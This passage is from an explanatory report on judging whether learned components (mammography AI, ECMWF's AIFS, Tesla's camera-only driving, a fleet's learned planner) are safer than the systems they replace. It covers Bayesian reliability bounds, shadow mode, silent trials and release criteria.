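The same numbers explain another result, the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% that epocrates reports. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers that screening found:

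sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity with AI support was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. Most of the increase comes from the roughly 74 additional cancers that radiologists in the AI group found at screening. Only about 11 fewer interval cancers came to light in the next two years. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel sees a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

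MASAI is the strongest evidence in this group because it is a randomised trial and the researchers waited for a result that matters to patients. But it covers only one country and one version of one product. The panel also cites non-randomised studies that found increases of 17% and 18% in cancer detection. None of these results shows whether fewer women die, which would take much longer to find out.

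### Weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs IFS, one of the leading models that use physical equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change. ECMWF also developed a learned model, AIFS. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), ECMWF trained AIFS first on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2018 and then on its own operational analyses. An analysis is an estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment, and it is the starting point for every forecast.

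A few years ago, learned weather models were still behind. The model in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) generally beat the one the US weather agency NOAA used in 2020, but generally lost to ECMWF's. The learned model's starting data could include information from up to 12 hours into the future, so the study shifted its results by six hours to remove most of this advantage.

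By 2024 ECMWF's own learned model was outperforming IFS on most measures. *AIFS* (2024) reports much lower errors than IFS after the first day of a forecast. On the first day, AIFS did worse when ECMWF checked both models against analyses. For some upper-atmosphere results, AIFS also looked worse against analyses, but not necessarily against weather-balloon measurements.

AIFS forecasts were also somewhat smoother than those of IFS, which can lower a model's average error without making its forecasts more useful. A forecast that puts a storm 100 kilometres from where it occurs counts as wrong in two places, where it predicted the storm and where the storm was. A forecast with no storm is wrong only in the second place, but it is useless to someone who needs a warning.

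ECMWF made AIFS operational in 2025 and continued to run IFS beside it. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes a gain over IFS of about one day for some variables, including wind speed at 100 metres, so a five-day AIFS forecast of these variables is about as accurate as a four-day IFS forecast. The update also prevented negative values in the output and brought the amount of light rain closer to that of IFS. A newer version also predicts ocean waves. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) checked this version and ECMWF's physics-based wave model against buoys and satellites, and found that the newer version's error in wave height was about 10% lower.

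ECMWF can't switch off the older system, IFS, because the AIFS forecasts in these evaluations start from analyses that IFS produces. AIFS replaces only the step that predicts future weather from those analyses. Most of the published scores come from ECMWF itself, although it can check forecasts against buoy, balloon and satellite observations, which neither model produces. The scores measure forecast errors, not whether people received better warnings.

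### Tesla's removal of radar

Tesla's recent history is closer to the fleet's situation, but the public evidence is much weaker. From May 2021, Tesla built its Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America without radar, relying on cameras and neural networks to detect other road users. The Truth About Cars' *Stuck in Reverse?* (2021) called the decision surprising because many companies developing automated driving combined cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

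Tesla at first restricted its new radar-free cars. Automatic steering worked only up to 75 mph and with a longer following distance. Some cars arrived without emergency lane departure avoidance or Smart Summon, which lets a parked car drive to its owner. Electrek explained that Tesla needed time to make sure these features were safe without radar. A software update began restoring some functions about a month later. By then, Tesla had lost some safety endorsements because of the change, according to a CNBC headline repeated in Stark Insider's *Tesla Model 3 and Y lose radar* (2021).

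Limiting speed and following distance is a sensible way to introduce a component whose abilities are uncertain, but restoring a feature doesn't prove that the new component is as good as the old one. Tesla kept radar for a while in the Model S, the Model X and cars for other markets, so in principle it could have compared crash rates with and without radar. A fair comparison would need to account for differences in roads, drivers and use of the automatic features. Tesla could not roll back the change in cars built without radar.

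Tesla later made a larger change, replacing much of its hand-written driving software with end-to-end networks, which turn camera images into driving decisions. Human supervision makes it harder to judge the effect on safety. If a driver takes over before a mistake causes a crash, the mistake won't appear in crash records. If a smoother system makes drivers less attentive, crashes could rise even though the software makes fewer mistakes. No independent study appears to have compared crash rates before and after either change while accounting for these factors.

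### Baselines, new sites and outcomes

Whether a learned component looks like an improvement can depend on which existing method it is compared with. The 2022 weather model was better than NOAA's but worse than ECMWF's. In replayed traffic, FlowDrive scored 91, well above IDM's 76 but slightly below the 93 of PDM-Closed, which only adds a search to IDM.

Suppose the fleet's learned planner has 1.8 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2 for the incumbent rule-based planner. Switching the whole fleet to the learned planner would prevent about 44 injury crashes a year. If the same effort could instead bring the rule-based planner down to 1.7, it would prevent about 66. A reasonable baseline is therefore the best version of the incumbent that could be in service by the same date, since it wouldn't be fair to count every improvement that someone might one day make to it.

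A good result at one site may not hold at the next. In the comparison by Wong and colleagues, the second sepsis model caught 60% of cases at the University of Michigan when alerts began at a score of 14. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, it caught 60% when alerts began at 37. Both sites had first trained the model on their own patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

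AIFS has an easier task than a learned planner driving in a new city, because it forecasts for the same planet it was trained on, and measurements show within days whether each forecast was right. The planner faces unfamiliar roads and drivers, and injury crashes there are too rare to provide such quick feedback.

The result of a comparison depends on the measure as well as the site. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, and a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, compared that version with version 2.1. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. It did no better on interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening (44.5%, against 45.0%).

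An accurate warning helps only if someone acts on it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 598 sepsis patients in which an alert in the patient's record came with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients had more days alive and out of hospital. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises another randomised study, which made septic shock alerts visible to staff at some sites before others. Almost the same share of patients received early treatment in both groups (39.0% and 38.9%). Involving the pharmacist may explain part of the difference in results, though the trials also used different models and patients.

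Driving scores can also hide how often a system causes collisions. On Val14 with reacting traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92.2 and FlowDrive with added rules scored 93.0, yet Le Large and colleagues counted 25 at-fault collisions for each. The higher score must have come from other aspects of the driving, so the fleet operator would have no reason to expect fewer injuries from it.

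## How much does the old system's safety record say about its replacement?

Some learned components have turned out safer than the methods they replaced and others less safe, so the fleet operator can't assume that its learned planner is an improvement. It can test the planner, but injury crashes are rare, so testing takes a long time. The current planner has a long record on the same roads. If the learned planner is probably at least as safe, it seems reasonable to count some of that record in its favour. How much depends mainly on how sure the operator is that the learned planner is no worse.

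### Testing the candidate on its own

Suppose the candidate drives n miles without a mishap, and its true rate is r mishaps per mile. If each mile is an independent trial, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A candidate with a rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a mishap, which statisticians express as 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

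The fleet's incumbent has 2 injury crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the candidate's rate is no higher, the operator needs 1.5 million miles without an injury crash. All 4,000 cars would cover this distance in two and a half days, but a pilot group of 40 cars would need 250 days. Even a candidate with half the incumbent's crash rate would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. After one such crash, the operator would need about 2.4 million miles in total to show the same thing.

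For deaths, the distances are far longer. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The whole invented fleet would need 15 months to drive that far, and the pilot group would need 125 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone can't provide enough evidence of safety.

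Counting more common events shortens the test. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), from a mailing-list discussion of the study, suggests counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags, which stop many crashes from becoming fatal, will still be in driverless cars. By Bishop's reading of the study's graph, about 1 million miles would then be enough. The website Driverless Future gives another reason not to count deaths, which is that a single crash can kill several people, so deaths are not separate failures of the driver. But a planner could crash less often than the incumbent and still cause more deaths if its crashes happened at higher speeds.

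In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue more generally that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. Critical aircraft systems must have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To give a system an even chance of running that long without failure, the observer would first have to watch it do so once, which would take about 114,000 years. The requirement is reasonable, because even at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Anyone who claims such a low rate after a feasible test must therefore have strong reasons to trust the system before the test begins.

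### Adding prior confidence

Bayesian inference combines such reasons with test results. The assessor first assigns a probability to every possible mishap rate (the prior distribution), then updates these probabilities as results come in. With few or no mishaps in the data, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, for which assessors rarely have evidence. They may choose a shape because it makes the mathematics easy, and it may contain optimistic assumptions they didn't intend.

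Conservative Bayesian inference requires less from the assessor. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to the 275 million miles. Their assessor starts with a 90% chance that the car's death rate is at most one hundredth of the rate for human drivers, but does not specify how the other 10% is spread over higher rates.

Many priors fit this statement. The method picks the one that gives the lowest confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If the test produces no deaths, this prior allows only two rates. It puts 90% probability on one hundredth of the human rate, which is the highest rate the statement allows, and 10% on a rate just above the human one. A car with that higher rate would fail the requirement but be hard to catch, whereas a much more dangerous car would soon cause a death.

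Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence after n miles without a death:

confidence = 0.9 × (1 − s)^n / [0.9 × (1 − s)^n + 0.1 × (1 − h)^n]

Here h is the human death rate per mile, and s, the safe car's rate, is one hundredth of it. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the safe car, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 2.1. Over 69 million miles, the safe car would have a 99% chance of causing no death and a car at the human rate would have a 47% chance, which gives a ratio of 2.1. With this prior confidence, 69 million miles without a death are enough, instead of 275 million.

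If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence that the car is safe, the odds have to rise by a factor of 171, and the requirement grows to 476 million miles. Starting confidence of about 50% gives a requirement close to the original 275 million.

The initial 90% thus saves more than 200 million miles of testing, so the assessor needs good evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a separate safety system that can stop the car and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. A developer's good record is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90%, but only if the new project is comparable to the earlier ones and "success"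 meant reaching the same very low rate.

A death during the test greatly increases the mileage required. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim of fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles, again with 90% prior confidence. After one death, their method requires 3.9 billion miles, while a prior that treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. The worst prior now puts the 90% on the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, one death in a million billion miles. A car that safe would almost certainly not have caused a death, so the death is strong evidence against a rate that low.

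### When the candidate is "probably no worse"

An assessor usually knows much more about the old system than about its replacement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out what the assessor can claim in this case. They use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on one occasion when it has to act, such as a reactor emergency. Both systems do the same job in the same surroundings.

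Let p be the incumbent's probability of failure on demand, and suppose for now that the assessor knows it exactly. Let c be the assessor's confidence that the candidate is no worse. If the candidate is no worse, its probability of failure is at most p. If it is worse, nothing in these two statements limits how bad it could be, so in the worst case it fails every time. The worst-case expected probability of failure is therefore

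c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

| Confidence that the candidate is no worse | Worst case if p = 0.001 | Worst case if p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.0101 |
| 0.9 | 0.101 | 0.1001 |

If we are certain that the candidate is at least as safe as the incumbent, the incumbent's record applies to it in full. At 99% confidence, the worst case is already 11 times the incumbent's figure of 0.001. Even if the incumbent's record were ten times better, the worst case would barely improve. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt about the change, which more years of data on the incumbent can't reduce.

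It is absurd to suppose that a planner which engineers have developed for years might crash on every trip. But it takes a test to rule this out, and the test can be short. Littlewood and colleagues extend the calculation to a candidate that has handled n demands without failure:

worst case = [c × p × (1 − p)^n + (1 − c) × z × (1 − z)^n] / [c × (1 − p)^n + (1 − c) × (1 − z)^n]

Here z is the failure probability of a bad candidate, chosen to make the result as large as possible. z has to be high enough to matter but low enough that the candidate could plausibly have passed the test. The next table applies this formula to the fleet, treating each mile as a demand and assuming that the incumbent's rate of 2 injury crashes per million miles is known exactly.

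| Candidate's miles without an injury crash | Worst-case expected crashes per million miles, c = 0.9 | The same, c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 2.4 | 2.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.04 | 2.004 |

The pilot group of 40 cars drives 100,000 miles in 17 days. By the 3/n rule, that distance alone would support only a claim that the rate is below 30 per million miles. Combined with the incumbent's record and 90% confidence that the candidate is no worse, the same distance lowers the worst-case expected rate to 2.4 per million miles. The operator could get the same result from a tenth of the miles if it had good reason to be 99% confident.

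These are expected rates, and they do not make the operator more certain that the candidate is no worse. The 10% probability that it is worse could lie just above the incumbent's rate of 2 per million, at 2.01 for instance. A planner with that rate would pass the test almost as often as one with a rate of 2, so in the worst case the confidence stays at about 90% however long the test runs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior can be cautious for one claim and not for another, so an assessor has to find the worst case again for each new question, such as how long the candidate can probably run without a mishap.

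The values in the table also never fall below 2, even if the learned planner is much better than the incumbent, because the assessor has only said that it is "no worse", which would also be true if the two were equally good. Littlewood and colleagues get below such a limit by adding beliefs about how good the incumbent might be. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the incumbent's failure probability is at most 0.001 and gives the incumbent a 50% chance of being free of faults. With 90% confidence that the candidate is no worse, 10,000 failure-free demands bring the worst case down to 0.000037. Freedom from faults is plausible for a small reactor shutdown program but not for a planner that has an injury crash every day or two, so the fleet operator would need direct evidence that the candidate is better.

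### Why the incumbent's estimate is a poor starting point

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the incumbent's probability distribution as the candidate's prior can be too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the candidate is better. An assessor might take this shortcut because it seems cautious to assume only that the candidate is as good as the incumbent.

Suppose, for example, that the incumbent's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01, and that the candidate handles 1,000 demands without failure. An assessor using the shortcut reasons that a system with a failure probability of 0.01 would almost never pass such a test, so the candidate's must be about 0.0001.

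But the candidate is known to be better than the incumbent, so if a bad incumbent has a failure probability of 0.01, the candidate's could be 0.001, for example. A candidate at 0.001 has a 37% chance of passing the test, so it is harder to detect than one at 0.01. Suppose the candidate's failure probability is 0.001 if the incumbent is bad and 0.0001 if the incumbent is good. Its expected failure probability after passing the test is then 0.00036, more than three times the estimate from the shortcut.

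The shortcut's relative error grows with the amount of testing. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the incumbent's expected failure probability is about 0.001 and the candidate is certainly no worse. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the shortcut and the worst case nearly agree, at 0.00047 and 0.00050. After 100,000, they are 0.000009 and 0.000026.

### How many new miles the old ones replace

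Zhao and colleagues apply the idea of a probable improvement to a software update. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs no miles of its own to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles, and if the assessor is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million.

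An assessor who ignored the old version could make the same claim after 69 million miles. This differs from the last figure because the calculation starts with 90% confidence that the new version itself is 100 times safer than a human driver. In the update example, the assessor has this confidence in the old version and believes only that the new one is probably no worse. If engineers have separate evidence for the new version, they should use it too.

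Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, study cases in which the assessor has separate evidence for both versions. They consider the international standard IEC 61508 too strict because it accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. A small change rarely makes a system much less reliable, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so.

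In the main example, the claim is a death rate of at most 1 per 100 million miles. The assessor is 90% confident that each version is 100 times better than this, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old. Without a comparison to the old version, the new one would need to drive 75.5 million miles without a death to support the claim. A moderately long record from the old version reduces this distance, with the greatest benefit at around 500 million miles. Beyond that, further miles without a death by the old version weaken the claim for the new one.

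This happens because the assessor's statements still allow the strange possibility that, if the old version is extremely good, the new one just misses the target. The longer the old version goes without a death, the more likely it is to be extremely good, so this possibility gets more weight. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object, since experience would rarely support such a belief. They advise the assessor to check whether the evidence justifies a further statement that would exclude this possibility. They also warn against picking whichever form of the "no worse" claim gives the most favourable result.

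*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a more recent, numerical example of weighing old evidence against new. A driverless car has operated in a city in autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios, such as rain in heavy traffic, make up 14% of scenarios in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones. On this basis, the paper assumes 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in the warmer months. The claim is that the car's probability of failure is at most 0.001 per scenario.

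In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. When the car has also completed 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence in the claim from 84% to 90%, and more winter driving would add little. The figures 14% and 9% suggest that summer is easier, but they don't produce the 90% confidence on their own. The example changes only the operating conditions, not the car's software, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The operator therefore can't assume that 1,000 failure-free scenarios with the old planner would replace about 120 with a new one.

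### Where confidence in a retrained network could come from

All these results depend on c, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no real case in which an assessor has quantified it. They chose the values in their examples arbitrarily. Regulators nevertheless use similar ideas, such as "substantial equivalence" for medical devices in the US.

A high value is easiest to justify when the change only adds a safeguard. Salako and colleagues describe adding an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action to an otherwise unchanged system. Unless the monitor interferes with the rest of the system, the new system can miss an emergency only if the old one would have missed it too. A retrained network may be better overall, but it can still fail in cases the old one handled, as in the regressions that Yan and colleagues found.

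Retraining may seem closer to fixing a bug, for which Littlewood and colleagues suggest c = 0.5 as a cautious choice, since programmers improve a program more often than they make it worse. Before any testing, that gives a worst-case failure probability of about one half. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and they cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

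Past replacements are another source for this value. Of the 61 new hip and knee implants in the Australian study, 44 were not clearly worse than the established ones, which would suggest about 0.72. Implants are a poor guide to planners, though, and some of the 44 may have been slightly worse. The operator's own releases would be more relevant, but by the rule for repeated successes, it would take 98 in a row that were no worse to reach 0.99.

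The operator would also have to know which of its releases were worse. With a new release every 30 days, the fleet would have about 36 injury crashes per release. If the next release had 45, the increase could easily be due to chance, but the new planner could also be 25% more dangerous. Counts of hard braking would give a faster answer only if they rise and fall with injury crashes. Testing both planners on the same recorded scenes could also raise confidence, but the candidate might do better in those scenes and worse on the road. A better component can also make the whole system worse if its specification leaves out something that the other components need.

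### Independent trials, similar conditions and accurate logs

The calculations treat each mile or demand as an independent trial, but real miles come in clusters that share the same conditions. All 4,000 cars could drive 1.5 million miles in two and a half days, but they would all have the same planner and drive in one spell of weather. If the planner has a fault that appears only on icy roads, driving 1.5 million miles in June would not reveal it. According to Salako and Muhammad, earlier work on conservative inference found that even small departures from independence can change the results considerably. Spreading the same number of miles over a year would make the test more informative but delay the decision.

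The conditions also have to be comparable. An operator will naturally choose easy roads and good weather for the first cars with a new planner, while the incumbent's rate of 2 crashes per million miles comes from the whole operation. A candidate with 1.5 per million on easy roads may be worse than the incumbent was on those roads. The operator needs the incumbent's rate for the same streets, hours and weather. That rate is less certain because it comes from a much smaller part of the old record.

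Finally, the logs have to be detailed enough to distinguish between kinds of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor that allows or blocks a car's planned movements. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two failures of each kind. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many dangers the monitor had missed. They found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when they try to be cautious.

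Some failures are hard to label. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, and engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done without it. Differences in logging can also distort a comparison between old and new. If the older logs missed a quarter of the incumbent's injury crashes, its recorded rate of 2 per million miles should have been about 2.7. An operator with complete logs for the candidate might then reject it for having a rate of 2.4, even though it was safer than the incumbent.

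## What can be found out before the new component has control?

Before the learned planner controls any car, the operator can collect some evidence that it is no worse than the incumbent. The operator can score the planner on recorded drives, test it in a simulator and replay past incidents with it. It can also run the planner on the road in shadow mode, with the incumbent still in control.

### Recorded drives, simulation and replay

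A recorded-data test runs the candidate on sensor data from past drives and compares its outputs with known answers. For a pedestrian detector, the answers are outlines people have drawn around the pedestrians in each image. Engineers can run the old and new detectors on the same images and list every case where the new one does worse. The test can't reveal a fault that appears only in conditions nobody recorded, and its results are misleading where the outlines are wrong.

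Developers usually compare a planner's path with the one that the human driver or the incumbent took, but there is rarely a single right path. A planner that waits for an oncoming car before passing a parked van scores badly if the human driver went first, even though both choices may be safe. The nuPlan competition showed that a good score on this comparison doesn't guarantee good driving either.

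In a simulator, the candidate's actions affect the situation it faces next. For example, if it steers left, the simulated car moves left. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo tests each candidate release in simulation. Engineers build a set of specific traffic situations for the operating domain, run the software through each one, and score it for collisions and serious injuries. The combined result has to meet their acceptance criteria. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also uses software to search for the conditions in which a simulated collision is most likely, and then tests variations of them.

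Simulation can reveal faults that build up over time, and it can include encounters too dangerous to stage with real people. It misses faults that depend on something the simulator leaves out, such as how the spray behind a truck looks to a camera. Zoox stages some scenes on closed courses because they are hard to reproduce accurately in simulation and rarely appear in its driving logs.

To replay an incident, engineers feed its recording to the new software and let the software drive. Replay is the most direct way to check whether an update has fixed a known fault. But recorded traffic doesn't react. If the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. An engineer then has to decide whether to count the crash as a failure of the software. Replay also can't test how the software handles kinds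 of incident that haven't happened yet.

### What shadow mode can't show

In shadow mode, the candidate runs without controlling the car, but under real conditions that include bad weather, worn sensors and delays in the car's computers. The invented fleet could test its learned planner this way over 600,000 miles a day. Faults such as slow responses, sudden changes of plan and obviously dangerous choices would show up in the logs.

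However, the car never carries out the candidate's decisions. Each new decision starts from wherever the incumbent has put the car, so the candidate's small errors can't accumulate.

Suppose a car in the centre of its lane has 80 cm free on each side. Once a second, the planner chooses how far to move the car sideways. The incumbent planner moves it halfway back to the centre. Candidate A always moves it 2 cm to the right, perhaps because it learned from drives in which the car never needed a correction. Candidate B makes the same correction as the incumbent, plus 2 cm to the right.

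While the incumbent drives, the car stays within 2 cm of the centre. The operator counts any choice within 5 cm of the incumbent's as agreement.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference from the incumbent in shadow mode | 3 cm | 2 cm |
| Distance from the centre after 15 seconds in control | 30 cm | 4 cm |
| Distance from the centre after 40 seconds in control | 80 cm, at the lane line | 4 cm |

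Both candidates agree with the incumbent at every recorded moment, yet A leaves its lane after 40 seconds in control. B settles 4 cm from the centre, where its correction cancels its pull to the right. The two behave differently when the car is well off centre, but the incumbent keeps the car near the centre, so more miles in shadow mode wouldn't reveal this difference. A 15-second simulated scene, the length that nuPlan uses, would end before A left its lane. Engineers could find the fault sooner by starting the simulated car 50 cm to the right. B would steer back at once, while A would reach the line after 15 seconds.

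Shadow mode also can't show how other people would have reacted to the candidate. If the candidate would have pulled into a gap where the incumbent waited, the log doesn't show whether the approaching driver would have slowed down. A more assertive planner would often end up in tight gaps that the incumbent avoids, so even a year of shadow mode would contain few examples of how it performs in them.

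### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals use the same method in silent trials, in which software records a prediction for each patient but clinicians don't see it. It matters less here that the software's output has no consequences, because the software only predicts an event, such as sepsis, and researchers can compare the prediction with what happens to the patient.

Epic's second sepsis model went through a silent trial at Mass General Brigham. Before any doctor relied on its scores, the hospitals could therefore learn that the model was less accurate for patients admitted from the emergency department.

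Hiding the predictions also keeps alerts from influencing which patients count as having sepsis. But ordinary care can still distort the results. If a doctor notices an infection and treats it early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and a justified warning then counts as a false alarm.

A hospital can learn from a silent trial how many alerts its staff would receive, but not how many they would ignore or whether patients would do better.

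### A simulated test of shadow mode

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how much shadow mode adds to earlier tests. They used a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects, and created new versions of each skill, some improved and some with deliberate faults. Each new version went through a sandbox, an isolated test with added disturbances, and then ran in shadow mode on the same inputs as the version in control. The table gives the average number of problems detected per run of the experiment.

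| Problem | Found in the sandbox | Found only in shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Actions near or beyond the permitted limits | 24 | 17 |
| Stalling until time ran out | 18 | about 7 |
| Weaker recovery after a failure | 6 | 0 |
| Unstable repetition of failed actions | 0 | 8 |

Of the detections, 60% came from the sandbox and 40% from shadow mode. The 7 in the table follows from this split. Unstable repetition appeared only in shadow mode because it depended on the timing of live inputs.

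One faulty version can cause many detections, so this doesn't mean that two in five faulty versions would have entered service without shadow mode. Qin and colleagues also estimated the effect of skipping a stage. The share of activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour rose from 0% to 6.2% without shadow mode, and to 12.5% without the sandbox. They calculated these figures mainly from existing results and reran only part of the experiment. The order of the stages matters too, because shadow mode got credit only for what the sandbox had missed.

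Qin and colleagues simulated everything, including the "live" inputs. They also designed their checks around the same kinds of fault that they planted, and accidental faults may be harder to recognise. They acknowledge both limits.

The full process, which included monitoring and rollback after activation, also kept only about a quarter of the average improvement from immediate replacement. At the end, the robot succeeded in 67.4% of tasks with the full process, 72.9% with immediate replacement and 65.5% with no updates, although the difference between the first two figures was not statistically significant. Immediate replacement left the robot with an unsafe final update in 60% of runs, compared with none under the full process.

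### Which disagreements to review

Shadow mode produces far more data than people can read. If each of the fleet's 4,000 cars drives for six hours a day and both planners make one decision a second, the fleet produces about 86 million pairs of decisions a day. If the planners agree on 99.99% of them, about 8,600 disagreements remain. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 90 people working full time.

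The operator has to choose which disagreements between the incumbent and candidate planners to review. It could start with those in which a short simulation of either decision ends in a collision or near miss. It should also review the moments before the incumbent crashed or braked hard, since these can show whether the candidate would have acted sooner. A random sample of the other disagreements would show how much this selection misses. Some agreements need review as well, because both planners can be wrong, just as both of Ariane 5's guidance units failed on the same input.

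A candidate that improves on the incumbent has to disagree with it somewhere, so the incumbent's decision can't serve as the correct answer. The engineers who built the candidate have an interest in the result, so a fairer judge is a panel of reviewers who see both plans without knowing which planner produced which, and who apply a definition of "dangerous" that the operator fixed beforehand. The panel would still be judging events that never happened, whereas in a hospital the patient's later diagnosis can settle many such disagreements.

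A high rate of agreement with the incumbent is weak evidence that the candidate handles emergencies well. Suppose the fleet meets an emergency that calls for hard braking or a swerve once every 100,000 miles, which works out to six times a day, and each lasts five seconds. Those emergencies account for 30 of the fleet's 86 million daily decisions. The candidate could get all 30 wrong and still agree with the incumbent on more than 99.9999% of decisions. If each of these emergencies led to an injury crash, the fleet would have at least 6 injury crashes a day instead of 1.2.

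### Separate estimates for each situation

One remedy is to keep a separate score for each kind of situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to do this with data from shadow mode and other tests. They divide the operating domain into combinations of conditions, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and count the component's successes (r) and failures (s) in each:

expected success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

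uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no data, the expected rate is one half and the uncertainty is 1. As results come in, the expected rate moves towards the observed rate and the uncertainty shrinks. If the car assigns an 80% probability to rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

Herd and colleagues applied the method to a network that finds people in street images.

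| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The rate is much lower in fog at dawn or dusk than the overall 65%. That group contains only 22 people, so by the same method the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 44%, which is still well below the overall rate. The range may be too narrow if the 22 people appeared in only a few images. Herd and colleagues suggest either not using the component in such conditions or collecting more data there first.

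Recombining the situations, with each weighted by how often it occurs, still gave an expected rate of 0.65, but the uncertainty was 21 times as large as when all images were pooled. Pooling makes the result look more certain than it is because it treats every image as evidence about the same fixed rate.

The study used an artificial data set and recorded images in which people had already marked every pedestrian. In real shadow mode nobody has marked the pedestrians, so the operator needs another way to learn that the detector missed one. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions, and ten conditions with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data. Every miss also counts equally, whether the person was far away or directly in front of the car.

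A condition that nobody listed gets no separate score. For example, a building fire on a sunny day would count as clear weather unless smoke was one of the categories.

### Twelve criteria or one risk figure

A developer has to use all this evidence to decide whether to release or wait. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that Waymo makes this decision again as it upgrades its software, introduces new vehicles and expands into new areas. If the evidence doesn't show that the system is ready, Waymo delays the change.

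In 2025 Waymo published twelve acceptance criteria for deployment decisions. According to its *Safe to Deploy*, the criteria help establish that the system meets its requirements, performs well in the planned location and use, and keeps known risks under control. They also help ensure that monitoring is in place to catch new risks. The criteria combine measurements with judgement, because Waymo believes no single measure can establish safety. A steering committee and a safety board oversee the decision.

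Zoox relies mainly on one estimate of risk, expressed as miles per collision, per injury and per death. The estimate adds up the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the company's operations, including mistakes by remote staff. Before any release that affects safety, the estimate has to meet a target that Zoox derives from human crash data for similar roads.

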